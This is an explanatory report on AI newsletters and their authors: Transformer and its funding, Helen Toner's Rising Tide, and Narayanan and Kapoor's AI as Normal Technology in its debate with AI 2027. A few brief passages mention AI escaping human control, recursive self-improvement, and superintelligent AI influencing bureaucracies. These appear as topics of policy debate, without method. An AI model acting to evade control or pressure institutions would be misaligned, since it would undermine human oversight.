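In 2025 he announced "Transformer 2.0", which turned a mostly one-person weekly into a staffed publication. Jasper Jackson came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, and Celia Ford, formerly of Vox and Wired, became its Bay Area reporter. Jamie Condliffe edited a new section for outside opinion. Early features covered tracking the location of AI chips to catch smugglers, AI's effect on the environment, and the fight over SB 53. Subscribers would get only two or three emails a week by default. Veronica Irwin has since joined as a senior policy reporter focused on Washington.

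### The article on SB 1047's opponents

In 2024 Hashim and Garrison Lovely, a journalist with his own Substack, wrote *Lies and deception*, an article about the campaign against SB 1047. People were already arguing about the campaign on Twitter, and Hashim wanted a properly reported account of it. The article accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of making false claims about the bill. It said that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had admitted months earlier that one of his claims was untrue but still had it pinned to his Twitter profile. Neither Casado nor the firm responded to a request for comment.

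Hashim told Filan that the article also dealt with "very misleading" claims by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford. Lovely returned to Li's part in the campaign in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Li had written in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would in effect destroy the open-source AI community. Lovely called this false, and the shutdown rule did cover only copies that a developer still controlled. He also noted that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who quoted her had mentioned it.

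In a letter to Senator Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that he aimed to protect Californians, but argued that the bill would not protect them and would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in technology. These were predictions rather than lies, but some of the opponents' other claims were plainly wrong. For example, the startup investor Y Combinator had promoted a version of the claim that an honest mistake could be perjury, which Brookings rejected.

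Hashim and Lovely went further and wrote that the bill's opponents had chosen profit over truth, which is harder to establish. They named Ball as a critic who had argued in good faith, but he too had misread the perjury clause, so the mistake alone doesn't show that anyone was lying. Casado's pinned tweet is better evidence of lying, because by their account he knew it was wrong.

### Who pays for Transformer

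Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains people early in their careers and places them in newsrooms, supports experienced journalists who want to cover AI, and gives grants for long reporting projects. Hashim was one of its journalists in residence when he opened Transformer to the public, and he is now on its leadership team. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work.

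Open Philanthropy also funds groups that appear in Transformer's stories. Fortune (2024) reported during the SB 1047 fight that it funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things". Hashim was investigating the bill's opponents at the time, and some of Tarbell's money came from Open Philanthropy.

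By September 2026 people were making this objection about the whole field. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and found many accounts describing warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign. A large share of the activity came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston agreed that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too. We can't tell from the critics' motives whether Coefficient's money affects what Transformer publishes.

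Under Transformer's rules, funders have no say in which stories it chooses and don't review its reporting. It also promises to disclose the connection when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. In his launch post, Hashim said that he believed AI needed regulation, that he had advised many AI safety organizations on communications, and that "the potential for bias is there".

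Transformer's staff have followed the disclosure rule in at least one difficult case. Ford's December 2025 article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, criticized the field that Coefficient funds. Ford reported that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, and she warned of groupthink among funders and researchers who share offices, friends and sometimes homes. She also told readers that Coefficient was Transformer's main funder.

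The article is decent evidence that the funder doesn't veto criticism. But a donor that can choose which publication to support doesn't need to interfere with individual stories. Transformer's stated premise is that transformative AI may be close and could pose serious risks to society, which is also why Coefficient funds work in this area. Coefficient's money probably matters most in allowing a newsroom with that premise to exist and hire reporters.

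### Rising Tide

Toner worked for the same donor, Open Philanthropy, as a senior research analyst. She then spent most of 2018 in Beijing and in 2019 helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank where she works on AI and national security. Outside policy circles, she is best known as one of the OpenAI board members who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023.

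Toner (2025) launched Rising Tide with posts on April 1, 3 and 5, then wrote roughly one or two a month into the summer. The newsletter's description, reproduced in Newsletterly's *Helen Toner*, promises "intermittent thoughts" on the transition to extremely advanced AI and calls CSET her "real job", but doesn't specify an audience. Both essays discussed below come to focus on what governments should do, but she explains terms such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) that a specialist would already know.

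The first post was *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Toner recalled that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought human-level AI might be 10 or 20 years away and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take decades. Their opponents saw no sign of it arriving in the next 30 years and wanted to focus on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Now some company leaders expect such systems within a few years, and many skeptics say 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. Toner concluded that governments should build technical expertise and support research into measuring and controlling AI, even if they believe the skeptics.

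Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives an example of a current long forecast. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, puts the full automation of remote work at around 2045. A reader of *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a copy of Toner's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought she was generalizing from tech circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon take their jobs, and they had laughed. The objection limits her claim about what experts believe but does little to undermine her advice, which only requires that a forecast of 10 or 20 years be plausible.

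The third post, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, dealt with terrorism. Many people in AI safety argue that advanced AI will help attackers hack power grids or make biological weapons, that society isn't ready, and that governments must therefore stop the most capable models from spreading. Toner accepted everything except the last step. The clearest version of the argument she knew was a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, securing the files that contain trained models, and building safeguards into the models.

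Toner objected that while training the best model keeps getting more expensive, matching any particular level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A model that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but to keep one dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, they have to watch more people every year. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

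She wrote that the danger remains, though defenders of open models often end their argument before addressing it. She proposed using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Governments could use this time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. She said these were only sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Better forecasts would start the buffer earlier, and a delay of some months or years before comparable open models come out would make it end later. By this reasoning, restrictions on open models like those disputed in SB 1047 could delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

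The plan depends on AI not moving too fast. Toner admitted that the buffer might be too short, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She didn't apply the argument to AI systems escaping human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that. She suspected that many supporters of nonproliferation really feared loss of control, and talked about terrorists because it sounded more respectable. When she pressed them, they often wanted only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

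### Evidence of readers in government

Clark gives a total readership for Import AI but doesn't say how many of those readers work in government. Hashim makes the boldest claims about his readers, though he names none of them. He wrote that his private summary went to "some of the most powerful people in government, academia, and non-profits", and told Filan that "quite a lot of policymakers" read the public version.

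The best independent evidence that Import AI reaches policymakers is Sacks's attack. Lee (2025) confirms in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was quoting the post in which Clark shared his essay. So a senior White House adviser saw something from Import AI within about a day and thought it worth answering. But he saw it on X and may never have opened the newsletter. He was also responding to an Anthropic executive, and might have ignored the same essay by someone with no company behind them.

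Members of Congress cited Li's op-ed in a letter against SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited it in her own statement. Neither Hashim nor Toner points to a legislator citing their work in this way.

Clark and Toner also have other ways to reach officials. Clark writes in *About* that he served on the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, and Toner works on policy at CSET. If an official repeats one of their arguments, it could have come from a meeting or a think-tank report rather than their newsletters.

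The newsletters seem to have earned respect among people who work on AI. Willison (2025) wrote in *8th March 2025* that he tends to ignore grand predictions from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that Import AI makes him take Clark more seriously. Forethought's article calls Toner's essay on timelines "great" and builds on it. A commenter on her nonproliferation essay wrote that they had been arguing almost exactly the same thing "internally", without saying whether that was inside a government or an AI company.

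## AI Snake Oil and the skeptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI Snake Oil became known for doubting claims about what AI could do, whereas Toner accepted that AI would help attackers and argued over how to respond. Kapoor, who used to work at Facebook, was Narayanan's doctoral student at Princeton. They began by attacking bad products, and by 2025 they were among the best-known critics of the idea that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would soon transform the world.

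### Slides, a newsletter and a book

On November 19, 2019, Narayanan shared slides on Twitter in which, according to VentureBeat, he claimed that "much of what's being sold as 'AI' today is snake oil". Tens of thousands of people downloaded them. In *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, the post that launched the newsletter in 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested an explanation for the response. They wrote that many people suspected a lot of the AI around them was fake but lacked the vocabulary or authority to question it, and now a computer science professor had done so. Their book came out on September 24, 2024.

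*AI Snake Oil* mainly criticized software that claims to predict people's futures, and never dismissed all AI as fake. An early post, *A sneak peek into the book*, praised the "stunning improvements" in image generators before turning to COMPAS, a tool that courts used to predict whether defendants would commit crimes if released.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to tools like one from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, the tool could therefore rely partly on a diagnosis a doctor had already made, but a useful warning has to come before the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor found similar errors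 in academic research. After they corrected these errors, models from some widely cited studies did no better than 20-year-old methods.

### Counting election deepfakes

They checked frightening claims about AI in much the same way. Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum and many journalists warned of a flood of AI-generated lies. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the results that December as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

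In 39 of the cases they found no intent to deceive. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to avoid government retaliation. They estimated that making each of the other 39 fakes without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or someone good at Photoshop, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known case, a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, was a fixed recording that an impersonator could have made.

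These estimates show that the fakes didn't need AI, but they don't measure how many voters the fakes fooled. At a few hundred dollars each, thousands of different fakes would also be expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that making lies was never the hard part. They argued that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so extra ones compete for the same audience. They acknowledged that the database might have missed many cases, but a German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 had a similar total, 133. Narayanan and Kapoor had first written that most of the uses were not deceptive, and later corrected this to half.

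### AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 the two published a much longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. The essay separates four stages that people often run together:

1. Researchers invent a better method or model. This can happen suddenly.
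2. Companies turn it into products. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because they had to learn on real roads where mistakes kill people.
3. People start using the products. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.
4. Organizations and laws adjust. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

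Narayanan and Kapoor argued that both the benefits and the harms of AI occur mostly when people use it. If so, employers, regulators and courts have time to respond, and many places to do so, however fast the models improve. They recommended preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage, an approach they called resilience. Their examples include early-warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

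Like Toner ten days earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected nonproliferation. They thought it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, with little to fall back on if one leaked or had a serious flaw. They cautiously recommended encouraging competition and open models, while acknowledging that this would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

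The four stages are more reassuring about jobs than about attacks, because a law firm has to retrain people and rewrite its procedures before AI changes much, but a terrorist doesn't have to wait for an industry to reorganize. For bioweapons, the essay argues instead that existing defenses, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against attackers who use AI.

### The new name

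In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after their essay. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. They therefore decided to spend more time on the medium-term future and less on the failings of current products, which had been the subject of AI Snake Oil. They are expanding the essay into a book for 2027.

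The new name, "AI as Normal Technology", caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" didn't mean boring or predictable, and that they weren't AI skeptics, at least by standards outside Silicon Valley. They wrote that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but it wouldn't have signaled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

### The reply from AI 2027

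Two weeks before the essay, the AI Futures Project had published AI 2027, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and quickly reach superintelligence. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had backed SB 1047. The timing was a coincidence, but journalists soon began presenting the two works as opposing views.

Alexander replied for the group in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious ones. Hospitals take years to buy a sepsis tool, but doctors can just open ChatGPT. The two sides also disagreed about how doctors were already using AI. Alexander cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said this seemed right to him as a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area,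 though the area is not typical. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

Alexander's best argument concerns AI companies themselves, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and adopt their own newest models at once. If those models speed up AI research, which then produces better models, capabilities could rise very fast even if hospitals and law firms carry on as before. Alexander expected this process, called recursive self-improvement, within two to ten years.

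Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Alexander is right that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop a company from automating its research. But his path from there to a transformed world relies on superintelligent AI overcoming other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Whether AI could do that is part of their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved self-improvement.

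They also disagreed about how far AI could surpass human ability. The essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because these events depend too much on chance and good human teams are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. Alexander asked why that limit should fall at the current human record, when forecasters had kept improving since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor said they had never meant a fixed limit, since people improve with better data and tools, including AI. That makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test, because the human team can use AI too.

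### What the two groups agreed on

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop at CSET, Toner's think tank, looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had drafted.

Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", a system that can do almost everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed it within ten years, things would not be normal at all. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

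They supported independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Both thought no one had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its makers intend.

The main disagreement was about what comes next. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, two years later than his estimate when AI 2027 came out, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

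### Testing the claims about scaling

Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis is hard to test against news of better models, because they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They wrote in September 2025 that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt the thesis, and that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 shouldn't persuade anyone of it. But two of their 2024 posts did deal with capability.

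Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI scaling myths" on June 27, 2024. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. They pointed out that scaling laws only describe how well a model predicts the next word, and don't guarantee new abilities. Developers were also running short of good data, and customers wanted cheaper, smaller models. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They wrote that there might be room to scale up another hundredfold, or "we may already be done".

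In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor discussed the question in *Is AI progress slowing down?* on December 18. As Willison (2024) summarized it, many people now thought that scaling up models was finished and that "inference scaling", which gives a model more computing power while it works on an answer, would take over. Narayanan and Kapoor later said they had been skeptical of this change of story because it was based on almost no new information. Two days after the post, OpenAI announced o3, which made large gains on very hard technical benchmarks. According to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, newspapers still ran headlines about slowing progress the next day.

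In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

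Anyone who took the June 2024 post as a warning that models would soon stop improving was badly misled. Its narrower claim, about scaling alone, has survived mostly because nobody tested it, since companies also changed how they trained models and let them reason for longer. The post suggested that models might learn to write code by practicing on their own output, and METR's tasks are largely software. But it expected subjects like coding to be exceptions, and METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The December post holds up better because it expressed doubt that progress was ending.

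METR's result doesn't settle the argument about adoption, because a time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, at a 50 percent success rate, not how many companies use it or what they gain. Narayanan and Kapoor were making the adoption argument before the models improved. They had already written in the June post that cost, more than ability, was holding back many applications.

### The missing quadrant

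By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had stopped suggesting that capabilities might level off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expected AI to keep improving quickly. They classified opinion by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles to its effects. In their account, many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions take only the obstacles seriously. They want to take both seriously, and announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL for that purpose.

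Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, used drug development as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and an opponent replies that clinical trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the opponent but also ask how to make trials faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement in their original essay, but they now take it seriously enough to measure it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's ability on tasks with checkable answers and its ability on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. METR's finding of progress on hard-to-score tasks doesn't refute this, because both abilities can improve while the gap grows. But a few rejected papers are weak evidence of where the limit is, and Narayanan and Kapoor plan to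 repeat the tests with newer models.

The new position also put Narayanan and Kapoor at odds with critics who had liked the old one. The two complained about resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Two weeks later the education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk against their label. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) pointed out that the word "normal" works differently as rhetoric.

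### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the other prominent skeptic on Substack, made a bolder claim about capability. He published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and started his newsletter that May. He argued that larger language models would keep making things up because scaling had not given them real understanding. He recalled in Fortune (2025) that the field had been "absolutely furious" with him. When reports of trouble with new models appeared in late 2024, he told TIME that AI had finally hit the wall, though he admitted there had been some further progress since his warning.

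METR's report weakens Marcus's case much more than Narayanan and Kapoor's. He could still argue that a model can finish a long task without understanding it, but the increase from one-hour to 27-hour tasks is hard to reconcile with his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

Gary Marcus had doubts about the technology and wanted it regulated. On May 16, 2023, he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked for safety reviews before companies release AI widely, similar to the government's reviews of new drugs, and for a new agency to oversee the technology. He thought unreliable systems were dangerous because companies were releasing them to millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, opposed requiring licenses to build or distribute powerful models.

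### Who read the skeptics

Narayanan's position at Princeton helped the 2019 slides spread, and the book then reached people who would never have subscribed to an AI newsletter. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* reviewed it for a general audience, and Jotwell, where law professors recommend scholarship, recommended reading the online essays after it. The deepfakes study appeared in the newsletter and on the website of Columbia University's Knight Institute. Nieman Lab's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* (2024) listed it for journalists the same day, and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that it matched his own analysis. The newsletter's "about" page once gave a readership of over 30,000, including policymakers. Its later subscriber count was much higher.

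Press coverage grew quickly after April 2025. Prospect called the essay important but "much less hyped" than AI 2027. By September, three New York Times opinion pieces had discussed it within a month, including one by Ezra Klein and one co-written by Eric Schmidt, whose nonproliferation paper Toner had criticized. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how Klein used the essay and AI 2027 to represent two visions of the coming years. Coverage of one therefore brought attention to the other. Narayanan also presented the argument at a World Bank conference, where his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarized the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

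People worried about AI risk read the skeptics. Kapoor and Narayanan each debated Kokotajlo, and they called his 2021 forecasts of the technology "eerily accurate", though not his forecasts of its social effects. Kokotajlo wrote an introductory note for the joint statement's cross-post on Substack. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argued over whether the label was misleading. One reported that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

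The two sides mostly engaged by arguing, and there is less evidence that they recommended each other's newsletters. Writers on the same side could also overlook each other's work. In 2026 someone posted *AI is not normal technology* on Substack and then on LessWrong, where a commenter said it seemed to repeat Alexander's reply from the year before. The author first saw Alexander's reply after publishing.
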